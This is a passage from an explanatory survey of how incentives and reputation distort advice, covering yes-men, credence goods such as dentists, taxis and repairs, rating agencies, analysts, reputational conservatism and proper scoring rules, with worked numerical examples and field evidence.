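| Blue report, blue core | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Blue report, orange core | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| Orange report, blue core | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Orange report, orange core | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |

Evaluators made their largest error on blue reports when 80% of cores were blue and a blue report proved wrong. Reporters misreported more often in that condition, so a wrong blue report was weaker evidence of a bad urn, because the reporter might well have seen an orange shell that matched the core. Evaluators should have been more lenient than in the other condition, but they were harsher. From the evaluators' estimates, Meloso and colleagues infer that the typical evaluator thought reporters were honest 65% of the time when 80% of cores were blue, and 50% of the time in the other condition. When most cores are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is usually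 right, and evaluators seem to have mistaken that accuracy for honesty.

The evaluators' mistakes made lying less profitable. When 80% of cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell could raise the evaluator's estimate by an average of about 10 percentage points by calling it blue. If evaluators had estimated correctly, the gain would have been about 22 points. When 60% were blue, honesty was better by about 2 points, a difference reporters may not have noticed.

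Meloso and colleagues then replaced the evaluators with computers. In one version, with 47 new reporters, the computer was programmed to treat every report as honest and to update correctly under that assumption. Honest plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds, when 60% of cores were blue, and hardly changed when 80% were. In another version, with 48 new reporters, the computer started with no fixed estimate of how honest reporters were and adjusted it using earlier rounds. Reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators. Early rounds contained a mixture of honest and false reports, so the computer's estimate of honesty never rose high enough to make honest reporting clearly worthwhile.

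## Advisers judged without any outcome to check

In the experiment with coloured balls, the evaluator always saw the core. Many principals have no such outcome to check. A firm that turns down a project seldom learns how it would have gone, and a patient with a new filling cannot tell whether the tooth needed one. The principal then has to judge the advice against its own opinion or accept the adviser's account.

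### Paid to agree

Many employers base pay partly on a supervisor's opinion. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment known for its piece rates, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus for cooperation, dependability and other qualities that only managers could assess. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to tell the boss what the boss already thinks.

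Suppose a boss asks an analyst how many more units a year, X, a redesigned product would sell. Nobody will ever find out X, because too many other things affect sales. The analyst's study gives an estimate S, and the boss has a rougher impression of her own, B. Neither of them had any idea of X beforehand. Both S and B are right on average, but the error has a variance of 100 for S and 400 for B. The boss wants the analyst to study carefully but can compare his report only with B, so she cuts his pay in proportion to the squared gap between the two.

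If he knew nothing of her opinion, his best guess of B would be S, and he would report it. But he has heard her talk about the product. Her remarks give him a hint H, which equals B plus an error with a variance of 500. As a guide to B, the study is off by its own error and by hers, which also have a combined variance of 500. He therefore gives the two equal weight:

R = 0.5S + 0.5H

An analyst who only wanted the best estimate of X would still give the hint a weight of 0.1, because the boss's impression is some evidence about sales. The pay scheme shifts another 0.4 of the weight from the study to the hint. In general, this shift equals the variance of the boss's error divided by the sum of the three variances. If the study gives 120 and the hint gives 80, the best estimate is 116, but the analyst reports 100.

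A boss who understands this can subtract her own opinion from the report, but she cannot fully recover S because she does not know exactly what the analyst thought he heard. The table shows her typical error (its standard deviation) after she corrects the report and combines it with her own impression.

| Variance of the error in the hint | Weight on the hint in the report | Typical error of the boss's final estimate |
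|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 8.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 125 | 0.8 | 18.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 20.0 |

Her typical error would be 20 without any analyst, so an analyst who knows her opinion exactly is no use to her.

The hint also gives him less reason to study carefully. Suppose the error variance is 100 for a careful study and 400 for a careless one. Without the hint, careful study lowers the expected squared gap between his report and her opinion from 800 to 500. With the hint, careful study lowers it only from 308 to 250, so the boss has to make his pay about five times as sensitive to the squared gap to get the same care.

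She may do better to pay a flat wage. The analyst would then do a careless study but have no reason to shade the result, and her typical error would be 14.1 instead of 15.5. She would also save the cost of his effort. Prendergast concludes that firms may forgo incentive pay to keep workers honest. In this example, even a tiny reward for agreement makes the analyst shade his report fully, because he has no objection to misreporting. If he disliked misreporting, he would shade less when the reward was weaker.

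Here the firm loses even when the analyst, unlike the construction manager, is indifferent to risk. Prendergast also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make firms centralise more decisions.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty, claiming that a well-designed "integrity contract" secures both and achieves the first best. In the example, such a contract might have the boss ask the analyst for two figures, the study's result and what he has heard of her opinion. She would then work out the average herself and pay him according to how close it comes to B. He would have the same reason to study as before and nothing to gain by changing either figure.

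But he would also lose nothing by adding 10 to one figure and taking 10 off the other. The boss can check him only against her own opinion, and two analysts who expect her to hold the same opinion will want the same contract, whatever they found in their studies. This version therefore relies on the analyst to tell the truth when he is indifferent. It also requires the boss to know how good his hints are.

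### Bosses who make their views known

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that Prendergast's model is incomplete because bosses with yes-men usually let everyone know what they think. If the model were the whole explanation, they would keep their opinions to themselves until the report was in. The post suggests that a senior manager who cannot check a department's work may judge its head by whether the staff agree with the head, which gives the head a reason to make sure they do. The post offers no evidence for this, and it also allows that bosses may simply want to show dominance.

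Another weakness of evaluation by opinion is that supervisors have favourites. Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms respond by making pay less sensitive to ratings and by following bureaucratic rules for rewards, even when everyone can see that a rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case. They warn that the alternative, checking supervisors' decisions directly, can turn supervisors into yes-men.

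### Sources that confirm what the audience believes

An adviser may have reason to agree even when nobody pays it to. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) study news outlets whose audience wants accurate reports but is unsure which outlets are well informed. Although the audience updates its beliefs correctly, it rates an outlet more highly when a report matches what it already believed, because a well-informed outlet is more likely than a poorly informed one to report what is probably true.

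The adviser on the new plant is in the same position if the firm never learns whether the plant would have succeeded. Suppose the accuracies and the starting reputation of 0.50 are the same as before, the adviser does not know its own ability, and the prior chance of success is 0.6. A firm that expects honesty raises the adviser's reputation to 0.54 after "go ahead" and lowers it to 0.46 after "stop". An adviser whose study points to failure therefore gains 0.08 in reputation by saying "go ahead" instead of "stop".

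If the firm were certain to learn the outcome, hiding the finding would instead leave the adviser 0.10 worse off, because "go ahead" would probably prove wrong. At this prior, the adviser can be honest only if the firm learns the outcome at least 44% of the time. At a prior of 0.55, 21% is enough. If the firm never learns the outcome, the adviser can be honest only when success and failure are exactly equally likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect less distortion on subjects where the audience later gets good evidence of the truth.

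A firm that thought success only 40% likely would rate an adviser who said "stop" higher. Two audiences can therefore hear the same two advisers, reason correctly, and trust different ones.

### What financial advisers told their clients

Clients can rarely tell from their returns whether financial advice was good, because markets rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to the advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients with different portfolios to advisers in the Boston area. ThinkAdvisor's *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research 'Sting'* (2012) reports 300 appointments, and Schoar (2025) gives a later total of over 450.

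Some of these clients had been chasing returns, or buying whatever had recently done well, which suits an adviser's financial interests. Others held either a large amount of their employer's stock or a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees, and neither suits the adviser. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made advisers money. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns, and they recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients whose low-fee portfolios were already sound.

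A wish to agree with clients cannot by itself explain this pattern, because advisers who wanted only to agree would have praised the index funds as well. The advisers seem to have gone along with clients' beliefs when doing so was profitable and argued with them when it was not. Schoar suggests that clients' existing beliefs may also limit the advice an adviser can give, since contradicting those beliefs would mean correcting the client in the middle of a sale. The visits cannot show whether the advisers believed what they said, as someone who sincerely thinks that active funds are better would give the same advice.

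### When the adviser also does the work

Financial advisers earn money from what they recommend, and so do dentists, mechanics and many others who diagnose a problem and then treat it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence goods* for goods and services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combined the separate models of these markets into one framework.

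Suppose a machine in the firm's plant breaks down. Three times in four the fault is minor, and a repair that costs the repairer 20 fixes it. Otherwise the fault is major and needs a repair that costs 60. The major repair also fixes a minor fault. The machine is worth 100 to the firm if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Only the repairer can tell which fault it is.

The repairer can cheat in three ways. It can do the major repair when the minor one would have been enough (overtreatment), do the minor repair when the machine needed the major one (undertreatment), or do the minor repair and charge for the major one (overcharging). The firm will notice undertreatment because the machine still doesn't work. Overtreatment and overcharging both leave the firm with a working machine, just as honest service would.

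The kind of cheating to expect depends on what the customer can check. If the firm pays only for a working machine but cannot see what the repairer did, the repairer will overcharge. It has no reason to overtreat, because the major repair would cost it an extra 40 and bring in no more money. If the firm asks for the old parts back, the repairer can no longer charge for work it hasn't done, but it may replace parts that were fine.

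### Why equal margins restore honesty

Suppose the firm can see which repair the repairer did, must pay for it whether or not the machine works, and cannot take the machine elsewhere after the diagnosis. The repairer posts its prices in advance. It then recommends whichever repair has the larger margin of price over cost, so a small change in price can completely change the advice:

| Price of minor repair | Price of major repair | Margins | What the repairer does | Firm's average gain | Joint gain |
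|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 10 and 10 | The repair the machine needs | 60 | 70 |
| 30 | 80 | 10 and 20 | Always the major repair | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 65 | 10 and 5 | Always the minor repair | 45 | 55 |

Cutting the price of the major repair by 5 leaves the firm 15 worse off, because the repairer stops recommending it. If each repair earns the same margin, the repairer gains nothing from a false diagnosis, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that it then gives an honest one. Although the firm cannot check the diagnosis, it can work out from the price list what advice to expect, because the model assumes that customers know what each repair costs the repairer.

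Repairers would choose these prices without regulation. Customers will pay more for honest service, so a repairer without competitors can earn 70 per customer with equal margins, compared with 55 if it always does the minor repair and 40 if it always does the major one. Competing repairers would cut both margins to zero, which also leaves them equal.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market eliminates fraud at no cost under three conditions:

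- All customers are alike, with the same chance of a major fault and the same value for a working machine.
- Once the expert has made a diagnosis, the customer is committed to having the expert do the work.
- The customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or the expert is liable for a treatment that fails to solve the problem, or both.

If the repairer is liable but the firm cannot see the work, the solution is a fixed price instead of equal margins, because the repairer will charge the higher of its two prices whichever repair it does. It will do the cheapest repair that works, which is also the efficient one. At a fixed price of 40, the repairer earns an average of 10 per job and the firm gains 60, the same as in the first row of the table. If the repairer is not liable and the firm cannot see the work, the repairer will always do the minor repair and charge the higher price.

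The commitment condition matters because, without it, the firm could refuse the major repair after the diagnosis. To earn 70 on each job, a repairer without competitors must charge 90 for the minor repair and 130 for the major one. The firm would accept these prices in advance, since it would pay 100 on average, but once it knew the diagnosis, it would not pay 130 to fix a machine worth 100. When customers can cheaply visit several experts, the models that Dulleck and Kerschbamer review predict overcharging or too much spending on repeated diagnoses.

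If customers differ, a seller may want to offer them different terms. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023) find in *Too Much or Too Little?* that the seller then gives them different amounts of advice, and that the resulting distortion depends on how the customers differ.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer see signs of equal margins in garages that set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate, and in travel agents' similar commissions on different bookings. But an expert with equal margins earns the same whatever they recommend, so even weak feelings about the customer can decide the advice. In laboratory markets where customers could verify the quality they received, equal margins did not solve the problem. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2016) attributes this to differences in how much sellers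 care about their customers' payoffs, and reports new experiments that strongly support the explanation.

### Taxi rides in Athens

Fraud in credence goods is hard to measure for the same reason it is hard to detect. An often-repeated estimate from a US Department of Transportation survey is that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Neither figure separates fraud from mistakes or excessive caution.

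Taxi rides mostly avoid this difficulty, since a driver who knows the city has no innocent reason for a long detour. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) examines rides in Athens, where the daytime fare was €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre. Fuel cost about €0.10 per kilometre, so drivers earned more than €0.50 from each extra kilometre, a clear departure from equal margins.

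In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), undercover passengers worked in groups of three, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination a minute or two apart. Hidden GPS devices recorded their routes. One passenger gave the destination in Greek and said nothing else. Another added, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the national fare rules either. The final total was 348 rides on 16 routes.

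Drivers took passengers who said they did not know the city on detours about twice as long as those they took with apparent locals. They overcharged about 20% of the English speakers, through false surcharges or manipulated bills, compared with about 5% of the others. The drivers cheated in whichever way they thought the passenger could not detect. Most drivers were honest, and the detours were modest. In the first 174 rides, unnecessary distance made up 8% of the average journey (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011). Drivers also seemed to cheat richer-looking passengers more in those rides, but the full sample showed no clear effect of income.

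Passengers who don't pay their own fares have less reason to check what they are charged. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports a later experiment in which some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers overcharged these passengers more often, which brings in more money without using any fuel, but did not take significantly longer detours.

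Averages like these may hide large differences between drivers. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) finds that some taxi drivers take detours regularly while others almost never do, and that drivers who take longer detours also detour more often.

Reputation does little to discipline drivers who cheat if passengers cannot tell they were cheated. Schneider's earlier undercover study of car repairs found that concern for reputation did not affect the service garages provided, though Schneider could not rule out incompetence as a cause of the bad repairs.

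### One patient and 180 dentists

The same doubt applies to medicine. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had slight decay confined to the enamel of a tooth. Four reference dentists agreed, in line with national guidelines, that he should not have a filling. Each of the 180 examined him, looked at the same X-ray, and gave him a recommendation and a cost estimate.

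Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth. If profit were the only cause, one might expect more agreement about which tooth to fill, so some of these dentists may have misread the evidence.

But the dentists' spare time suggests that money matters too. The chance of an unnecessary recommendation fell by more than one percentage point for each extra day of waiting for the next appointment. A dentist with free appointments earns something from any filling, whereas a busy one would have to turn away other work to do it. Neither how expensive the practice was nor the number of dentists nearby made a significant difference. However, Gottschalk and colleagues did not control how busy each dentist was, and less competent dentists may have more free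 appointments.

They did control how the patient presented himself. On some visits he wore clothes and accessories that suggested a higher income, and on some he mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online service and was waiting for its opinion. When he did not mention the service, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment significantly less often if he looked richer. Mentioning the service made no significant difference overall.

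Patients can sometimes influence what doctors prescribe by showing medical knowledge. Gottschalk and colleagues describe experiments by Janet Currie and others in Chinese hospitals, where doctors received a share of the money from the drugs they prescribed. When healthy students described flu-like symptoms, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of them. The figure was 39% among students who signalled that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. That knowledge applies to any patient with flu, but the need for a filling depends on the condition of the particular tooth, which the patient cannot assess.

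## Advice that decides whether it will be tested

The dentists' patient would have learned equally little whatever the dentists advised. The firm, by contrast, sees how its plant performs only if it builds the plant. By influencing that decision, the adviser's recommendation also affects the evidence the firm later uses to judge the adviser.

### A rejection that nobody can check

Suppose the prior chance of success is 0.4 and the usual adviser does not know its own ability. It is right 90% of the time if able and 50% if weak. A study that points to success raises the adviser's estimate to (0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.609. If the firm expects honesty, the adviser's reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.643 after a correct call and falls to 0.167 after a wrong one, as before.

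| Recommendation | What the firm learns later | Adviser's expected reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead (honest) | Whether the plant succeeds | 0.609 × 0.643 + 0.391 × 0.167 = 0.457 |
| Stop | Whether the plant would have succeeded | 0.391 × 0.643 + 0.609 × 0.167 = 0.353 |
| Stop | Nothing | 0.58/(0.58 + 0.50) = 0.537 |

In the last row, the firm can judge the adviser only by the recommendation. With a prior of 0.4, able advisers' studies point to failure 58% of the time and weak advisers' studies 50% of the time, so "stop" is mild evidence of ability.

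The adviser would lose 0.10 by hiding its finding if the truth always came out. But if a rejected plant leaves no evidence, the adviser gains 0.08 by advising against a plant it thinks will probably succeed.

A firm that understands this will treat "stop" as uninformative and leave the adviser's reputation at 0.50. That is still better for the adviser than 0.457, so it says "stop" whatever it finds. If the firm gains 100 from a success and loses 100 from a failure, honest advice would lead it to build 46 of every 100 such plants. 28 would succeed and 18 would fail, for an average gain of 10 per plant considered. Instead, the firm builds none of them and never learns whether its adviser is any good.

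*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) analyses this problem. An investor who turns down a start-up may never learn whether it would have been profitable, and a referee who recommends rejecting a paper can keep it obscure enough that nobody questions the verdict. Camara and Dupuis show that when only a favourable recommendation produces evidence, the adviser can be honest only if the prior lies between one half and the adviser's average accuracy. Here that accuracy is 0.7, so the prior must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 if the firm always learns the truth. The firm therefore loses honest advice on projects that it expects to fail but would have pursued after a favourable study.

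Missing evidence does not cause this harm when the firm is mildly optimistic. At a prior of 0.6, the firm still learns nothing about the plants it rejects, but an adviser with bad news can hide that news only by saying "go ahead". The firm would then build the plant and probably discover the mistake, so the adviser is honest.

Camara and Dupuis call the result a barrier to entry. Reviewers who worry about their reputations will favour products from established firms and reinforce low expectations of newcomers. Holmström had argued that managers pass up risky projects to protect their reputations. A firm might respond by asking consultants which projects to pursue, but this may not solve the problem because consultants also have careers to protect.

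The firm may sometimes learn how a rejected plant would have performed anyway, perhaps because a competitor builds a similar one. If this happens often enough, the adviser can be honest, as with Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlets.

Advice is also more useful here when advisers know their own ability. Able advisers then report every favourable finding, weak ones report about 59% of theirs, and the advice is worth 12 to the firm on average, compared with 10 if every adviser were honest. The result that all useful advice is lost at this prior therefore depends on the assumption that advisers are as unsure of their ability as the firm is.

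### A critic whom people believe

Pavesi and Scotti find that a better reputation can make advice less credible when the adviser has a stake in the decision. Camara and Dupuis find that this can also happen when the adviser has no stake, because a more trusted adviser can do more to prevent a test of the advice.

Suppose a critic reviews a film by a little-known director, and such films have a 40% chance of being good. Enough people will see the film to settle whether it is good, unless the review lowers the audience's estimate of that chance below 20%. The critic is as accurate as the adviser and privately thinks the film is good. In the table, the audience expects an honest review.

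| Critic's reputation | Audience's estimate after a bad review | Does the audience find out? | Critic's expected reputation after a good review | After a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.457 | 0.353 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | No | 0.883 | 0.913 |

The critic with the higher reputation is 80% sure that the film is good but prefers to pan it, because a bad review keeps audiences away and so prevents a test that the critic might fail. With these figures, a critic can be fully honest only with a reputation between 0.25 and 0.57. Below 0.25, the critic is too unreliable to trust their own finding when it contradicts the prior. Above 0.57, a bad review is persuasive enough to prevent the test.

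Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. Their conclusion that a critic who cannot be fully honest conveys nothing seems too strong. If audiences know that the critic pans some good films, they will discount a bad review, and enough of them may see the film to test the review. The example also has an equilibrium in which the critic with a reputation of 0.90 praises about 43% of the films it likes.

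The effect also matters more with a large audience than with a single client. A bad review from the less trusted critic may keep some people away but still leave enough viewers to show whether the review was right. When a single firm decides, an adviser's "stop" is tested only if the firm builds anyway. In that case, the less trusted adviser is honest because the firm does not follow its advice.

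### Bad ratings that help to cause failure

Credit ratings affect how much interest a borrower pays and whether some investors are allowed to lend to it, so a low rating can help cause the failure it predicted. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) models a rating agency whose ratings can have this effect. In the model, the evidence about a project that gets a bad rating is misleading, whereas in Camara and Dupuis's example it was missing.

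In this model, a strong agency always knows whether a project is good, while a weak one has no useful information. Each agency knows which kind it is, but investors see only the rating and whether the project succeeds. A bad project always fails. A good project succeeds after a good rating but fails with probability β after a bad one, because its financing costs too much.

If a weak agency gives a bad project a good rating, the failure exposes it at once. If it gives a good project a bad rating, the project may fail anyway, and investors cannot tell that the rating was wrong. Solving Mariano's model for an agency with a reputation of 0.80, when 60% of projects are good, gives these results:

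| Chance that a bad rating sinks a good project (β) | How often a weak agency gives a good rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the agency conforms to what investors already expect. In the last row, it gives every project a bad rating even though most projects are good and it has no evidence against any of them. Mariano shows that this caution extends to projects with better than even prospects only if the agency's reputation is above (1 + β)/(1 + 2β), which is two-thirds when β is 1. An agency with a better reputation has more to lose, so it has more reason to prefer the rating that will hide its mistakes.

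Mariano finds that competition leads weak agencies to contradict public opinion more often, because an incumbent that fears replacement wants to look as though it has precise information. The incumbent also gives more good ratings, because a bad one may lead the borrower to seek a rating from a rival, which could then build a reputation at the incumbent's expense.

Two studies of real ratings agree with the direction of that last prediction. Becker and Milbourn (2008), in *Reputation and competition*, found that ratings became friendlier to borrowers after a third agency entered a market that two had dominated. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) summarises research in which ratings tended to be stricter and timelier, but also to give more false warnings, when the global agencies had more market power. Neither finding shows that agencies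 gave bad ratings to hide their errors. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so competition may lead to friendlier ratings because borrowers can take their business elsewhere. Mariano leaves that conflict of interest out of her model to show that reputation alone can distort ratings.

### Analysts judged by whether traders follow them

A stock's true value may never become clear, so investors may judge an analyst by what happens in the market after a recommendation. But the recommendation itself affects the market. In *Learning about analysts*, Rüdiger and Vigier (2019) study an asset that is worth either 0 or 1, but nobody ever observes which. In each period, a new trader arrives with a private impression of the analyst's ability and hears the latest recommendation. The market later sees both the recommendation and the trade.

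If traders who doubt the analyst go against her advice, their trades reveal their doubts and the market learns about her ability. But if her reputation is high enough, even the doubters follow her, so their trades reveal nothing about her ability. A weak analyst can then keep her reputation by recommending "buy" and "sell" as often as a good analyst would.

In one simulation, a good analyst would be right 55% of the time, but the actual analyst knew nothing about the asset and started with a reputation of 0.25. The first five trades all agreed with her recommendations by chance, which raised her reputation to 0.91. Traders soon stopped testing her, though her lucky streak later ended. Over 30,000 simulations with different figures, traders gave a weak analyst no effective test in 34% of the first five periods and in 10% of the first 20.

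An analyst who knows nothing cannot hide how little she knows indefinitely. If she keeps recommending "buy", the price rises until traders who doubt her think it is unjustified and sell. An analyst with some real information may be able to hide the limits of what she knows forever, if traders know little about her. She has to make her recommendations informative enough that doubters still want to follow them, so traders eventually learn what the asset is worth. They learn more slowly than they could because she also distorts her recommendations to match the pattern of a better analyst's.

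This reassuring result requires the asset's value to stay the same. Rüdiger and Vigier show that if the value keeps changing according to a known random process, even an analyst with no information can hide her ignorance forever.

### Why a senior adviser might play safe

The example of the cautious critic covered a single film review and a particular prior. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) ask more generally how strong the evidence must be before an adviser recommends taking a risk, and whether the answer changes as the adviser's reputation grows.

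In their model, the adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing, and they assume it leaves the adviser's reputation unchanged. The principal adopts a risky recommendation with probability λ, which is higher for advisers with better reputations. If the principal adopts it, everyone sees whether it succeeds.

Let G be what the adviser gains from a success through a better reputation, L what it loses from a failure, and b any bonus for success. An adviser who puts the chance of success at p expects the risky recommendation to add

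λ × [p(G + b) − (1 − p)L]

The adviser recommends the risk if this is positive, so the lowest acceptable chance of success is

p̄ = L/(L + G + b)

λ cancels out. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest that senior advisers are cautious partly because principals follow their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. But the same thing makes their successes more visible, and a recommendation that the principal rejects costs the adviser nothing in this model. How often the principal follows the advice therefore has no effect on the threshold.

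The threshold rises with reputation if L grows relative to G + b. Lukyanov and Vlasova write the condition in terms of how fast each quantity changes with reputation, which in this notation is

p̄ × (rate of change of G) ≤ (1 − p̄) × (rate of change of L)

The usual accuracies of 90% and 50% meet the condition if there is no bonus and the adviser values each point of reputation equally:

| Adviser's reputation | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
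|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.257 | 0.86 |

The adviser at 0.90 loses less from a failure than the adviser at 0.50, but has so little left to gain from a success that the threshold is still higher. If success instead brought the adviser at 0.90 a gain of 0.3, perhaps through a prize open only to eminent advisers, the threshold would fall to 0.46.

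Senior advisers have a higher threshold, but they recommend fewer risks only if it rises faster than the strength of their evidence. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that a given finding implies the same chance of success whoever reports it. If a good reputation reflects greater accuracy, however, the same finding should make a senior adviser more confident. With even prior odds, a favourable finding puts the chance of success at 0.58 for the first adviser in the table, 0.70 for the second and 0.86 for the third, exactly matching their thresholds. All three would therefore recommend the risk if the prior were slightly above one half, and none would if it were slightly below.

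The paper also does not establish how often its condition holds. An appendix tries to derive the condition from normally distributed findings, but in that derivation an adviser's reputation after a failure falls as the initial reputation rises, whereas Bayes' rule implies that it should rise. The main proof takes the reputations after success and failure as given, although they should also depend on the threshold, because an audience that knows an adviser recommends only near-certain successes will interpret a failure differently.

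Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest that reputation may have other effects over a whole career, with little-known advisers taking risks to build a record, then becoming cautious once they have one.

### When easier work discourages advice

A failed project does not always reflect badly on the adviser, because the client may have carried it out poorly. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) find in *Endogenous Vindication* that making it easier for clients to work hard can discourage advice, because a failure then reflects worse on the adviser.

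Suppose a project can go ahead only if an engineer certifies it. The engineer cannot forge a favourable finding but can withhold one. The project succeeds only if it is sound and the client puts in enough effort. Projects are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the engineer has the usual accuracies and a reputation of 0.50. A success raises that reputation to 0.643 however hard the client worked. If the client works hard enough for a sound project to succeed half the time, a failure lowers the reputation only to 0.42, because poor execution may have caused it. If the client works hard enough to make a sound project certain to succeed, a failure lowers the reputation to 0.167.

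The engineer's average reputation stays at 0.50 in either case, so an engineer who doesn't mind risk has no reason to avoid the test. An engineer who dislikes risk and whose future pay depends on reputation does. If the engineer values a reputation of r at √r, being tested lowers the engineer's expected utility about six times as much when the client works at full effort as at half effort.

Lukyanov and Vlasova compare two ways of lowering clients' project costs. Lowering the fixed cost of starting a project never reduces the amount of advice, because clients gain more from each project and a failure reveals no more about the engineer's ability than before. Lowering the cost of extra effort also increases clients' gains, but it makes them work harder, so a failure reveals more. In some cases the engineer then permanently stops issuing certificates, even though every project would have gone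 better than before. Clients lose all the benefit, and nobody learns whether the engineer is able.

The proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. The engineer's concern for future pay and dislike of risk must together outweigh concern for the client. If outside evidence about the engineer occasionally appears, the public eventually learns the truth, but clients may still lose more from the missing projects than they gain from cheaper effort.

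### What data would test the theory

Neither paper by Lukyanov and Vlasova tests its predictions on data. *Reputational Conservatism* predicts that senior advisers recommend risky options less often than juniors and succeed more often when they do. A researcher could check both patterns with records of recommendations, decisions and outcomes. A higher success rate would prove little by itself, because senior advisers may be better at their jobs or receive different cases. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest using committees whose membership rotates for reasons unrelated to the cases, which would help to separate the effect of status from the effect of the cases.

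The broader claim that advisers reject things to avoid judgement is harder to test, because rejection usually prevents anyone from seeing how the option would have turned out. But some rejected options are tried elsewhere, as when one journal publishes a paper that another turned down, or one investor funds a start-up that another refused. If the theory is right, advisers should be more willing to support promising long shots in fields where rejected ones often get a second chance, because mistaken rejections are more likely to be discovered there.

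In 2014, Camara and Dupuis used their model to estimate the ability and bias of film reviewers. They assumed that the model describes how reviewers behave, so their estimates don't independently test it. A laboratory experiment could test it more directly. In the experiment with coloured balls, evaluators always saw the core. If they instead saw it only after one of the two possible reports, researchers could count how often reporters chose the other report to avoid being checked.

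## How to pay for advice

Many of the advisers discussed so far shaded their advice to protect their reputations. A firm can't control how a mistake affects an adviser's reputation, but it can decide what to pay the adviser afterward. Suppose the adviser cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, and the firm sets in advance what it will pay for each combination of advice and outcome.

### Paying for a forecast

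Paying an adviser more for a confident forecast that proves right can encourage it to exaggerate. Suppose the firm asks the adviser for r, the probability that the plant will succeed, and pays r if the plant succeeds and 1 − r if it fails. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1, so it claims to be certain.

A proper scoring rule sets pay so that the adviser expects the most from reporting what it believes. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, which Li and Libgober (2023), in *Implementing Evidence Acquisition*, trace to Glenn Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. It pays

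1 − (y − r)²

where y is 1 if the plant succeeds and 0 if it fails. An adviser who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 gets 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure, an average of 0.79. If it says 0.9 instead, it gets 0.99 or 0.19, an average of 0.75.

An adviser who believes p and reports r expects to be paid 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The p(1 − p) term reflects its uncertainty about the plant. Its report affects only the (r − p)² term, which is zero when it reports what it believes. Ottaviani and Sørensen's adviser could convey which way its evidence pointed but not how strongly, because it was protecting its reputation. Under this payment rule, the adviser would also reveal the exact strength of its evidence if the money at stake mattered more to it than its reputation.

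### When the forecast decides whether the project runs

The rule can score a forecast only against an observed outcome. Suppose the firm builds a plant only if the forecast is at least 0.6, and learns nothing about a plant it doesn't build. It then has to choose what to pay when it doesn't build.

If the firm pays nothing when no plant is built, an adviser who believes the probability is 0.5 earns nothing by reporting it. By reporting 0.6 instead, the adviser gets the plant built and can expect to earn 0.74, so the firm builds a plant it would have rejected after an honest report. If the firm instead pays 1 when no plant is built, an adviser who is at all uncertain always advises against building, because an uncertain forecast earns less than 1 on average.

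A payment of 0.76 works because an adviser whose belief is 0.6 expects to earn that much by saying 0.6. An adviser with a lower belief expects less than 0.76 from claiming 0.6, so it prefers to see the plant rejected. An adviser with a higher belief expects more than 0.76 from an honest forecast.

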